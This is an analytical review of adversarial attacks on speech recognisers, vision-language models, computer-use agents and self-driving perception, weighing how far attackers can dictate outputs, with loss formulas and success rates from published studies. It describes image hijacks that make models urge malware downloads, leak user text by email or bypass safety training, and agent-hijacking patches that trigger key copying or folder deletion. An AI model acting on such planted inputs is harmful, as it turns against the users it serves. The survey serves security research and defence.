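Most of this work assumed full access to one model and to the exact input values it would receive. When the teams tried a second model, it usually still made errors, but not the ones they had chosen. Metzen and colleagues added their fixed-scene pattern to images for a different segmentation network. The overlap between its output and the correct map fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the overlap with the map they wanted was only 9.5%. Cisse and colleagues played altered recordings to the Google Voice application on a phone, and the transcripts they published are garbled English that nobody had chosen.

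Captions were a partial exception. Chen and colleagues tried their altered photographs on a second captioning model and looked for similar captions instead of identical ones. On a word-overlap score from 0 to 1, the best set of captions scored 0.534 against the target captions. The two models' captions for the same unaltered photograph scored 0.649 against each other, so a much higher result was unlikely. But even unrelated captions share words such as "a" and "on", and the new captions still scored 0.339 against the original ones. The changes to the photographs were also about ten times as large as in the main experiment.

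Speech recognition has the longest record of attempts to remove these limits. Carlini and Wagner reported that their recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, and that even faint random noise could break them. They could make versions that survived such noise or MP3 compression, but only with changes about 10 to 15 decibels louder. According to *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019), the CommanderSong attack worked through the air but had been tested only on music clips. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) still describes such attacks as typically detectable by human hearing, and its experiments in making them less noticeable assume full access to the model.

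Transfer proved harder in speech than in images. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *The Faults in our ASRs*, found that gradient attacks on speech systems "almost universally fail to transfer", even between two copies of a network trained on the same data with the same settings and random seed. They note that attacks on the fixed signal processing ahead of the network depend less on the particular model.

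Two years later, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found an important exception in newer speech models, which first learn from large amounts of unlabelled audio. They altered 85 recordings using a few such models, with other sentences of similar length as targets, and played the files to 12 more. The results depended heavily on how the new model had learned:

| Models that received the transferred attack | Match with the chosen transcript | Loss of the correct transcript |
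|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on similar audio | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on different audio | About 20% | 100% |
| Four without this pretraining | Under 8% | 63% to 91% |

The match is one minus the word error rate, so 50% means that roughly half the words came out as chosen. Carlini and Wagner would have counted such a transcript as a failure, but the match is far higher than earlier attacks had achieved. It resulted from pretraining, which developers had adopted to improve accuracy. Olivier and colleagues think pretraining leads different models to learn similar features, which a chosen transcript needs to transfer from one model to another.

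*TransAudio* (2023) proposes another targeted attack that aims to transfer chosen outputs between models. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) tries to make altered audio resemble a chosen recording in its general acoustic features, so that the attack depends less on one model. The 2025 paper still describes dependence on a single target model as a significant limitation of most existing methods.

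Several of the newest black-box papers try only to cause transcription errors, which is easier than producing a chosen transcript. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, report a 98% success rate at causing such errors without access to gradients. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) likewise aims for a high error rate on a model the attacker cannot inspect. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which also studies untargeted attacks, explains that a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a specific and often lengthy output. The success rates in these papers are not evidence that black-box attackers can choose the transcript, though the papers don't rule it out.

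The first step of the argument therefore holds for an attacker with full access to the model and its digital input. Carlini and Wagner's experiment comes closest to meeting all four conditions for output control, because they picked many targets at random and produced every one exactly. For an attacker without that access, the best of these speech results is a partly correct transcript from a model similar to the attacker's own. The experiments do not show whether control extends to models that answer questions and follow instructions, or whether a machine would act on the output the attacker chose.

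## Images that dictate what a language model says or does

The captioning and speech models of 2017 and 2018 took only an image or a recording as input. A vision-language model takes an image and a question, so an image altered to make it produce a chosen sentence may work with one question and fail with another. The attacker therefore needs an image that works whatever the user types.

### Matching a behaviour

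Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, dealt with this by training one image on thousands of questions at once. Their method, behaviour matching, starts from a rule B that gives the reply the attacker wants to each question q. It then searches for a single image x that makes the model follow the rule across a large collection C of questions:

x̂ = arg min Σ_{q ∈ C} L(M(x, q), B(q))

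M(x, q) is the model's output for image x and question q, and L is the same loss an attacker would use to make the model answer one question with one chosen sentence. The team trained on up to 52,000 everyday instructions and tested on 1,000 others, so a high score means the image works on questions that were not used in training.

In the simplest case, an image makes the model give the same reply to every prompt, such as a sentence telling the user to download a file from a malicious website. A harder case is an image that makes the model copy the user's own words into a command that would email them to the attacker, so the correct output changes with each prompt. Images can also be trained to get the model past its safety training.

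Some behaviours are hard to write out as a list of replies. The team wanted the model to answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, and for this they let the model supply the targets itself:

B(q) = M(x₀, p + q)

Here x₀ is an ordinary picture and p is a written instruction, placed before the question, to believe the false fact. The altered image has roughly the same effect as the text p. The method matches the model's probabilities for every token instead of its final text, because most questions get the same text with or without p. For example, an instruction to believe that the Eiffel Tower has moved doesn't change the answer to a question about the capital of the United States.

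The target was LLaVA, an open vision-language model that contains a 13-billion-parameter language model. For the fixed sentence, an output counted only if it matched exactly. The unaltered picture scored zero on both tasks below.

| What the attacker could change | Fixed sentence | Copying the user's words into a command |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixel, without limit | 100% | 100% |
| Every pixel, by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels | 99% | 73% |
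| Every pixel, by up to 4 levels | 94% | 80% |
| Every pixel, by up to 2 levels | 0% | 0% |
| A patch in a fixed place, 20% of the image | 100% | 92% |
| A patch in a fixed place, 7% of the image | 95% | 4% |
| A patch in a random place, 80% of the image | 99% | 36% |
| A patch in a random place, 51% of the image | 98% | 0% |

The copying task failed sooner as the limits tightened, which makes sense because the image has to encode a rule, not just a sentence. Its results were better at 4 levels than at 8, so the figures probably vary a lot between training runs.

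Planting the false fact was harder still. With no limit on the image, the model answered 85% of 20 test questions as if the tower were in Rome, compared with 100% when the team typed the instruction. The figure fell to 40% at 32 levels and 5% at 8 levels. When the attack worked, it also affected related answers, such as naming the Tiber as the river beside the tower.

The patches that could appear anywhere in the picture came to include readable words from the chosen sentence, such as "download" and "guide", along with a downward arrow and what looked like the Windows logo. Bailey and colleagues suspect that a patch with no fixed position can't exploit quirks of one part of the network, and has to use features the model interprets the same way anywhere. If so, hidden pixel patterns and visual prompt injection are less distinct than they seem, because an attacker who optimises for changing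 conditions may end up with something close to a written sign.

The main weakness of the fixed-sentence test is that it used only one sentence. In an appendix, the team trained five more images to make the model copy the user's words between randomly chosen dictionary words, and these succeeded 90% of the time on average. This is better evidence that the attacker could choose what the model says, though five targets is still a small number.

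### Why pixels were easier to attack than words

In 2023, attackers could control these models much more effectively through images than through text. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, and the gradient predicts the effect fairly well. But an attacker can change a token only by swapping it for another, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a swap because it describes tiny changes.

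*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested whether added text or altered images could make a chatbot produce a chosen abusive word or short phrase. With up to 30 tokens of added text, the better of two existing text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such language. Altered images succeeded every time on three open vision-language models. One of these, Mini GPT-4, used Vicuna unchanged as its language model, which suggests that the attack succeeded because it used images, not because the chatbot was weaker. However, the standard was easy to meet, because the target in the text tests was only one to three tokens long and a reply counted if the phrase appeared anywhere in it, even if the model then retracted it.

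The text attacks were too weak for their failure to show that the chatbots could resist adversarial text. Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on GPT-2, a small older model. They first tried huge numbers of short inputs until they found some that produced a rare next token, then ran the attacks on the same problems, which were now known to have solutions. The better attack solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. They conjectured that better text attacks would succeed, and the text input that later made LLaMA-7b-chat print a paper's abstract is some evidence for this.

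Bailey and colleagues ran a stronger text attack against LLaVA, with 32 added tokens. It produced the fixed sentence exactly in 13.5% of tests and never completed the copying task. Most of the failed outputs in the fixed-sentence tests contained the sentence followed by stray tokens, so counting only exact matches makes the gap between text and image attacks look larger than it was.

### How much text an attacker can dictate

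A language model turns each input token into a long list of numbers, its activations, before doing anything else. Fort skipped the tokens and altered these numbers directly, then measured how long a string of random tokens he could force the model to produce. His results fit a simple formula:

t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls, and f is the fraction of each token's activation values that the attacker can change. If the attacker wants one alteration to produce n different outputs in n different contexts, the available length is divided by n. t_max is the output length at which the attack works half the time, so the length an attacker could rely on is shorter. The constant κ depends on the model and ranged from about 24 to 128 across eight small models, so controlling the activations of a single input token was enough to dictate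 dozens of output tokens.

We can express the same result as an exchange rate between bits the attacker controls and bits the attacker dictates:

χ = d · p / (κ · log₂ V)

In one model with 1.4 billion parameters, each token's activations consist of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, so controlling a single token's activations gives the attacker 32,768 bits. With those, the attacker can fix 128 tokens of output, or about 2,000 bits, which works out to about 16 bits of input per bit of output. This ratio was between 15 and 25 for the five Pythia models and reached 49 for one of the others.

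Replacing ordinary tokens was more efficient by this measure. On the smallest Pythia model, the attacker had to control about 8 bits for each bit of output, compared with 22 when changing activations. But a token carries only about 16 bits, so the attacker had to replace about eight tokens to dictate one token of output. Changing activations is the stronger attack because activations carry many more bits.

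Vision-language models feed pictures into the language model as activations, which is why Fort thought his result mattered for them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 1.2 million bits. At 25 bits of input for each bit of output, that would be enough to dictate about 3,000 tokens. This extrapolation is probably generous, because Fort put no limit on the size of his changes to the activations and made them directly in text models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. An attacker with an image has to go through the vision encoder, which may not be able to produce the activations the attacker needs. Still, 3,000 tokens is far more than a paragraph, so a shortage of input bits is unlikely to stop an attacker from dictating one.

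The attack also kept some of its control when the altered activations were far from the output. On the smallest Pythia model, it was just as strong with 100 unrelated tokens in between. With about 2,000, altering the activations of one token could still dictate about eight output tokens.

### One image for many questions

Training on thousands of questions is slow, and Bailey and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for each image. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, get a similar effect by training on one question and two paraphrases of it. They first looked at why an image trained on so few questions usually fails on others. When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token contributes. In successful attacks, some parts of the network gave more weight to the image than to the question.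 This pattern persisted when the image worked on a new question and disappeared when it didn't.

They therefore added a term to the loss that rewards this pattern directly:

L_total = L + λ Σ max(0, r − A_img / A_txt)²

A_img is the average attention that a token of the chosen reply gives to the image, and A_txt is the average attention it gives to the question. The sum runs over the tokens of the reply and many parts of the network. Once the ratio reaches the threshold r, the term drops to zero and the search concentrates on the reply. The constant λ sets the weight of the extra term.

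The team tested four open models. They had full access to each model and could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. They used five target replies, from a single word to a long sentence, and counted only exact matches. The "ordinary attack" in the table is projected gradient descent on the sentence loss alone.

| Model | Same question, ordinary attack | Same question, Attention Hijacking | Unrelated question, ordinary attack | Unrelated question, Attention Hijacking |
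|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 98.0% | 23.8% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 97.8% | 3.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 88.0% | 1.6% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% | 98.0% | 29.6% | 64.5% |

The attention term seems to account for most of the gain. When the team removed it in a test on InternVL-2.5, success on unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14.0%. But making the image dominant may not fully explain the gain. Another version of the term, which pushed the model to ignore the question and spread its attention evenly over the image, reached only 20.0%, so the way the attacker makes the image dominant also matters.

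Wang and colleagues also tried nonsensical targets, which are a hard test of whether an attacker can choose the output because the model would never produce them unprompted. With the original question, InternVL-2.5 produced strings of up to 60 unrelated words exactly in more than 90% of attempts. Success declined as the strings grew towards 100 words, and fastest on unrelated questions. Strings of this length are far shorter than 3,000 tokens, but more than long enough for a false warning or a set of directions.

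In another experiment, researchers optimized images to make InternVL-2.5 answer that there was nothing in the picture. The model then gave wrong answers to 95.6% of other yes-or-no questions about the objects shown. It got 22% wrong with unaltered pictures, so the alterations account for most of the errors, but not all of them.

### Attacking only the vision encoder

An attacker can also ignore the language model and work on the part that processes the picture. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, choose a second picture as the target and alter the first until the vision encoder produces nearly the same numbers for both:

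L = ‖v(x + δ) − v(x*)‖²

Here v is the encoder, x + δ is the altered picture and x* is the target. If the match is close enough, the language model receives a description of the wrong scene. In one example, a model called a military tank an ambulance.

The method takes little compute because it attacks only the encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models tested. On one model it took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole system ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

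Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with random target pictures and had another language model judge whether the resulting descriptions matched the targets. The success rate depended mostly on the model: 41% to 47% for Granite-Vision, 26% to 30% for FastVLM, 9% to 25% for Qwen2.5-VL and about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Attacks that only had to make the description wrong succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four models. Some of those successes may reflect ordinary damage to the picture, because the largest changes were about 51 brightness levels per pixel and the paper doesn't compare the attacks with random noise of the same strength.

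Attacking the encoder alone, like the 2017 attack on a captioning model's image classifier, gives the attacker some control over what the model identifies in the image, but not over the wording of the reply. It also seems a poor way to deliver instructions. Bailey and colleagues tried to make an image produce the same internal numbers as a written prompt, but could not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour.

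### From sentences to commands

An attacker who can choose what a model writes can do more harm when software acts on the output. Computer-use agents take screenshots, use a vision-language model to choose the next action, and turn its answer into clicks, typing or commands. An attacker who can put an image on the screen can therefore feed input to the model without changing the user's request. *MIP against Agent* (2025) proposes hiding altered regions in a desktop background or a social media post, where an agent would capture them in its screenshots as it works.

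Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, measured how far such an attack gets. They placed altered image patches on web pages they controlled and gave agents harmless tasks that involved visiting those pages. The patches were meant to make the agent run a damaging command, such as copying a private key, deleting a folder or stopping a service. With 15 such goals, two kinds of page, four harmless tasks and five open models, there were 600 cases:

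- The model produced the attacker's text in 84.5%.
- The agent's software accepted it as the intended action in 47.0%.
- The command had its intended effect on the computer in 20.3%.

About three-quarters of the apparent successes therefore failed in the end. Some of the loss may reflect a difference in measurement, since Liu and colleagues describe the first figure as an offline measure and the other two come from live runs. An agent could also fail after accepting a command, for instance because the wrong window was active.

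A 20.3% success rate is still serious for an attack that an attacker can easily repeat. In some of the successful attacks, the agent ran the damaging command and then returned to the user's task, so the user might not notice. But the conditions favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues trained each patch on the same model it would attack and kept it in the same position on the page. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, where it could type commands. A screenshot also captures the attacker's pixels almost intact, which a camera would not.

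In a vehicle, more or fewer attacks could fail between the model's output and its physical effect, depending on how much other software checks the output first.

### Models the attacker cannot inspect

Nearly all of this control depended on access to the target's parameters, which companies don't publish for their closed models. The obvious alternative is transfer, which means training an image on one model and using it on another, but this has mostly failed to produce chosen replies. Bailey and colleagues trained images on LLaVA and tested them on BLIP-2, another open model, then did the reverse. The success rate was 0% both ways. They next trained a single image on two models together. It worked 99.8% of the time on one and 80.6% on the other, but never on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so the image had made the chosen reply somewhat more probable there.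 They suggested that training on more models might improve transfer.

After two more years of work, these images still do not seem to transfer well between models. Wang and colleagues took images that succeeded on InternVL-2.5 and tested them on the other three models. They report weak transfer for their own method and the three they compared it with, and suggest that this is because the models distribute attention too differently. Zini and colleagues leave transfer between models to future work.

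All these tests used open models, mostly with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so they don't directly measure how a closed frontier model would respond. But if an image that makes one small open model produce a chosen sentence doesn't work on another, an attacker has little reason to expect it to work on a much larger model with an unknown design.

Attacks that change what a model sees have worked better. Bailey and colleagues cite two 2023 papers, one of them on Google's Bard chatbot, in which altered images made models misread what a picture showed, even though the attackers had no access to those models. Bailey and colleagues argue that these methods won't easily extend to hidden instructions, for the same reason that their own attempt to imitate a written prompt failed. Attackers may therefore be able to make a closed model misdescribe a scene long before they can dictate its reply.

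Attackers can also often get the access they need, because many companies build products on open models. An attacker can download the same model and train an image on it. For an attack on the encoder, the attacker's model might only need to share that component with the target. Zini and colleagues note that the 3-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen use the same vision encoder, so an image made with less compute on the small version could in principle mislead the large one, although they did not test this.

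Against a fully closed model, an attacker can avoid the transfer problem by turning to visual prompt injection, which doesn't require the model's parameters.

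## Whether attacks survive in the physical world

The second step in the argument for escalation is that attacks still work in the physical world. The altered images that dictated a model's reply reached it as computer files, with every pixel exactly as the attacker had set it. To attack a vehicle, someone has to print a pattern or project it onto something, and a moving camera then has to photograph it.

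Printing an adversarial pattern and viewing it through a camera alters it in several ways. Printers can't reproduce every colour. As the camera moves away, neighbouring points of the pattern blur into one pixel, so fine detail disappears. A change of angle stretches the pattern, and the light changes its brightness. Faint digital attacks are fragile because they rely on the combined effect of thousands of tiny changes, each matched to the weight of one particular input. If the pattern shifts so that each change lines up with an unrelated weight, the attack works no better than random noise.

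### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first systematic test in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They altered photographs, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight in front of them in ordinary indoor light. They did nothing to help the attacks survive printing and photographing. The table gives the share of images that an ImageNet classifier labelled correctly when each pixel could change by up to 16 brightness levels. Each row comes from 102 randomly chosen photographs.

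| Attack | Altered image as a file | Photo of the altered print | Photo of the unaltered print |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, any wrong label | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps, one chosen label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The crude one-step attack was almost as effective after the images were printed and photographed. The targeted attack was the most effective on digital files but the least effective on paper, where it lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about 11 percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues think that attacks made in many small steps depend on subtler changes, which printing and photographing are more likely to erase. Printing and photographing undid 72.2% of the targeted attacks on images picked at random, and 87.5% on images picked because the digital attack had worked with high confidence. These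 figures understate how often the targeted attack failed, because an attack counted as surviving if the label was still wrong, even if it wasn't the label the attacker had chosen.

Digital tests of one effect at a time suggested why some attacks fail in the physical world. Changing brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the untargeted attacks and less than 20% of the targeted ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the attacks made in many small steps.

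### The 2017 dispute

A car approaching a sign sees it from many distances and angles. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation would protect self-driving cars from adversarial examples. They expected an altered stop sign to fool the car only within a narrow range of distances, so a majority vote over recent video frames would still detect the sign.

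YOLO is a standard object detector, which finds each object in a scene, draws a box around it and labels it. In tests at half a metre from small printed signs, the most effective of three attacks cut YOLO's detection rate from 65% to 29%. At a metre and a half, YOLO found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, but it missed so many unaltered signs at that distance that there was little room for an attack to show any effect. Another set of altered signs did more damage from further away, probably because the pattern was coarser. So distance seems to have stopped only the attacks that relied on fine patterns.

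The team also attached larger printed signs, still smaller than real ones, to an actual stop sign and drove towards them. YOLO rarely got one wrong. Its clearest failure was labelling a sign a sports ball in two frames.

Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could make adversarial examples that worked from most viewpoints. They suggested that, if not, the whole phenomenon might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

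Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, answered within days. He conceded that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. A classifier labelled one altered picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but labelled it correctly when he enlarged it by 0.2%. But he had also made pictures that kept fooling the classifier despite random changes of scale, rotation, position and noise.

### Optimising over many views

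Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, which they call expectation over transformation:

x̂ = arg max E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))], averaged over transformations t from T

Here x is the original object or picture and x′ the altered one. T is the range of conditions the attack should survive, t is one of them, and t(x′) is what the classifier receives under it. The first term rewards the chosen label y*. The second penalises visible change, where d measures how different x and x′ look under the same conditions and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

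At each step, the attacker samples a new batch of random views, computes the gradient for each and averages them. Averaging favors changes that help in most views, because changes that help in only one tend to cancel out. This is much like training one image on thousands of questions so that it works on a new question. For a solid object, t includes rendering it from a given viewpoint. Each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of the colors of points on the object's surface, plus a constant, so the attacker can compute how a change to the surface would alter the image.

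In a digital test on 1,000 photographs with random targets, the classifier gave the chosen label in 96.4% of random views. Without the attack, it gave that label 0.01% of the time. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, drew a target for each at random and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints:

- The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2.
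- It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in 10.

The classifier had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. This is good evidence that an attacker can choose the label a classifier gives an object seen through a real camera, although only two objects were tested and the attackers had full access to the classifier.

It only partly answers Lu and colleagues. The longest camera distance in the optimisation was only a fifth greater than the shortest, whereas a sign looks eight times as wide from 5 feet as from 40. An attack that must work across a wider range of conditions generally needs a more visible change, and if the range is wide enough, no change will work.

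### Patches and stickers

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, averaged over scenes as well as views, so that one printed patch would work against any background:

p̂ = arg max E[log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))]

The operator A applies the transformation t to the patch p, then pastes it into a scene x at location l. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After someone put the printed patch on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

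Brown and colleagues compared their patches with an ordinary picture of a toaster, since an attacker could simply put one on the table instead. In digital tests on 400 photographs for each patch size, the picture was much less effective than the patches, including one tested on a model that had not been used to train it. The evidence for the printed patch is weaker. The paper gives no success rate for it, and on an outside company's phone app it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

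The patch works because a classifier must give one label to a whole scene. Brown and colleagues expected a detector or segmentation model to label the patch a toaster without changing how it labels the rest of the picture. That would be an appearing attack, which makes a system detect an object that isn't there, but it wouldn't hide the banana.

Road signs were the subject of Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted a classifier to read a stop sign as a particular speed limit, and their search minimised three terms:

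λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

The mask M confines the change δ to the areas the stickers will cover, and the first term keeps that change small. The last term is the average loss J for the chosen label y* over many pictures xᵢ of signs. Tᵢ moves the stickers to match the sign in each picture. Some pictures were real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because simulated views may miss physical effects.

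The middle term, the non-printability score, steers the search towards colours that a printer can produce:

NPS(δ) = Σ_c Π_p |c − p|

For each colour c in the pattern, the score multiplies the distances between c and all the printable colours p. If c matches a printable colour, one distance is zero and so is the product, so the penalty applies only to colours that the printer cannot match.

Many physical attacks add a further term for smoothness, usually the total variation:

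TV(δ) = Σᵢⱼ √((δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − δᵢ,ⱼ)²)

This measure grows when neighbouring pixels differ, so reducing it favours broad areas of colour, which are more likely than fine speckle to survive blur and distance.

Eykholt and colleagues tested two classifiers that they had trained themselves. The figures are the share of images that received the chosen speed limit.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier trained on | Still images | Frames from a moving car |
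|---|---|---|---|
| Printed replica of the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | Mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The US classifier read the unaltered signs correctly in the still images and the driving test, so its errors came from the attack. It misread most frames, so the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed would not have corrected the result. But each still-image figure rests on only 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the car drove in a straight line at no more than 20 mph. The team also tried only one target for the stop signs, although the classifier could distinguish 17 signs, which would allow about four bits of choice.

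The researchers cut the sign out of every frame by hand before classifying it, which favored the attacker more than any other condition of the test. With more random cropping, the stickers' success rate fell to an average of 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the other.

### From classifiers to detectors

A self-driving car has to find signs in uncropped images. In October 2017, Lu's group tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the stickered signs. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that the stickers fooled neither. It argues that an adversarial pattern is hard to design when the detector draws its own box around the sign, because the box's position varies slightly. At the time, the group saw no evidence that a physical object could be made to fool a detector.

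Two months later, members of the same group had made a physical stop sign that often fooled a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised three stop-sign patterns over frames from videos filmed while approaching real signs. When they pasted the patterns into video files, Faster R-CNN found the sign in only 12 of 260 frames, compared with all 260 before the attack. When they printed the patterns, it found two of the three about as often as an ordinary stop sign nearby. It found the third and most extreme pattern in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for the ordinary sign. The gap may understate the effect, because the ordinary sign was smaller and so harder to spot.

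The result also depended heavily on the background. Faster R-CNN detected a bright print of the extreme pattern in 1 of 35 frames against trees, but in 22 of 24 close-up frames against the sky. Altering only part of the sign, as stickers do, mostly failed. This was a hiding attack because the search only lowered the detector's score for "stop sign". It didn't aim for any other label, so labels such as "kite" were accidental.

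Improved stickers soon fooled object detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) confirms that the original sticker designs did not fool a detector, then extends the method to make a detector ignore a real stop sign or see one in stickers that people would overlook. The second attack gives the attacker some choice over what the system detects. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled the detector Faster R-CNN, using patterns that people would probably notice, though they would still recognise the stop sign.

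Lu and colleagues were right that ordinary attacks lose their effect as the view changes and that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. But they were wrong to treat the failure of these attacks, which ignored changing views, as a reason not to worry about attacks designed to work across views. Athalye was right that deliberate effort would overcome the problem, but his examples fooled classifiers. Fooling a detector from a moving car took further work and much more visible patterns.

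Attackers may still succeed with visible patterns, since drivers are used to graffiti. Faint patterns can also survive printing, at least under easy conditions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an attack that uses a real printer and camera while searching for a pattern. The attacker computes the loss from a photograph of the print, then adjusts the digital image as if printing had not distorted it. With changes of at most 16 brightness levels, this often reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. But the test used six square pictures that the researchers photographed and cropped, so it doesn't show that such faint changes would fool a car driving past.

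### Attacks on the sensor

An attacker can also interfere with the light that reaches a sensor, or with the way the sensor measures distance.

Attacks that use projected light are similar to ordinary sticker attacks. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations, which project a pattern of light onto an object and leave no trace once the projector is off. Because the attacker computes the pattern, they can aim for a particular error. Shining a laser into the camera is cruder. In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) explain that lasers can create misleading patterns in the picture, but that earlier laser attacks needed constant adjustment, which made them hard to use in real time.

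Other attacks alter the sensor itself. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a dotted sticker on the lens, which affects every picture, so the attacker doesn't have to touch a sign. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies scratches that change the distances a model estimates. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift" attack that uses tape over a camera or lidar (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). All three attacks require access to the vehicle. Because the alteration stays on the sensor, it can bias everything the sensor records, but the attacker can't adjust it to the scene and so probably has little control over what happens at a given moment.

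Lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. A delay of one nanosecond corresponds to about 15 centimetres, so an attacker who sends back a false pulse at the right time can put a point at a chosen distance. Comparing lidar with a camera should expose many such fakes, because the camera image shows nothing there. Duke University's news release *WARNING* (2022) describes a way round this check. A camera measures an object's direction much better than its distance, so researchers put false points along the line of sight to a real object, where the two sensors still agreed. This let them control whether the object seemed nearer or farther away than it was, but not what the system took it to be. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* lists successes against six perception designs, some of which combined lidar with a camera,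 and the attackers didn't need access to the models.

An attacker can spoof lidar without special electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) uses mirrors, which are cheap and passive. A mirror deflects the lidar's pulse, so the lidar may receive no echo from the mirror itself or may put a reflected object in the wrong place. The attacker chooses where to set the mirror, but its effect changes with the vehicle's position.

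Vehicles can also estimate distance with two cameras side by side. The software looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them:

Z = f·B/s

Z is the distance to the point, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. One stripe looks much like the next, so the software can match the wrong pair and measure the wrong shift. If an obstacle 20 metres away produces a shift of 25 pixels, software that measures 30 pixels puts it at about 17 metres, and software that measures 20 pixels puts it at 25 metres.

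The University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described an attack based on this weakness. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and a following vehicle's perception system estimated that part of it was close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. By changing the pattern, an attacker could make an obstacle seem nearer or farther away, and so choose the error rather than just cause one. The release gives no success rates. According to the release, ordinary fences can cause the same mistake, so any success rate would need to be compared with how often they do.

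The second step therefore holds for simple outputs, such as a label, a missing sign or a false distance, and mostly when the attacker knows the model or can reach the sensor. None of these experiments used a camera input to make a system produce a chosen sentence or series of actions. A false distance must also survive the rest of the vehicle's software to affect how the vehicle drives. In *SoK*, a review of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) map the conditions under which such an error passes from perception through planning and control to a physical effect.

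## From a missed sign to a driving error

A self-driving car can miss a stop sign in many camera frames and still stop at the line. The third step in the argument for escalation is that controlling the model also gives control of the machine, so the evidence must include driving errors as well as detection errors.

### How a modular system absorbs errors

Many self-driving systems are modular, meaning they split the work among separate programs. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement. Detection finds objects in each camera or lidar frame. Tracking links detections of the same object across frames. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Another program works out where the vehicle is, often by comparing sensor data with a detailed map.

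Each part can stop an error from going further. A tracker typically starts following an object only after several consecutive detections and drops it only after several consecutive misses, so a single false detection or miss changes nothing. A second sensor may contradict the first, or the map may already contain the sign. The planner ignores objects that are not in the car's way. Even a wrong command has little effect if it is brief. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared for one frame of a 20-frame-per-second camera slows by less than 1 mph.

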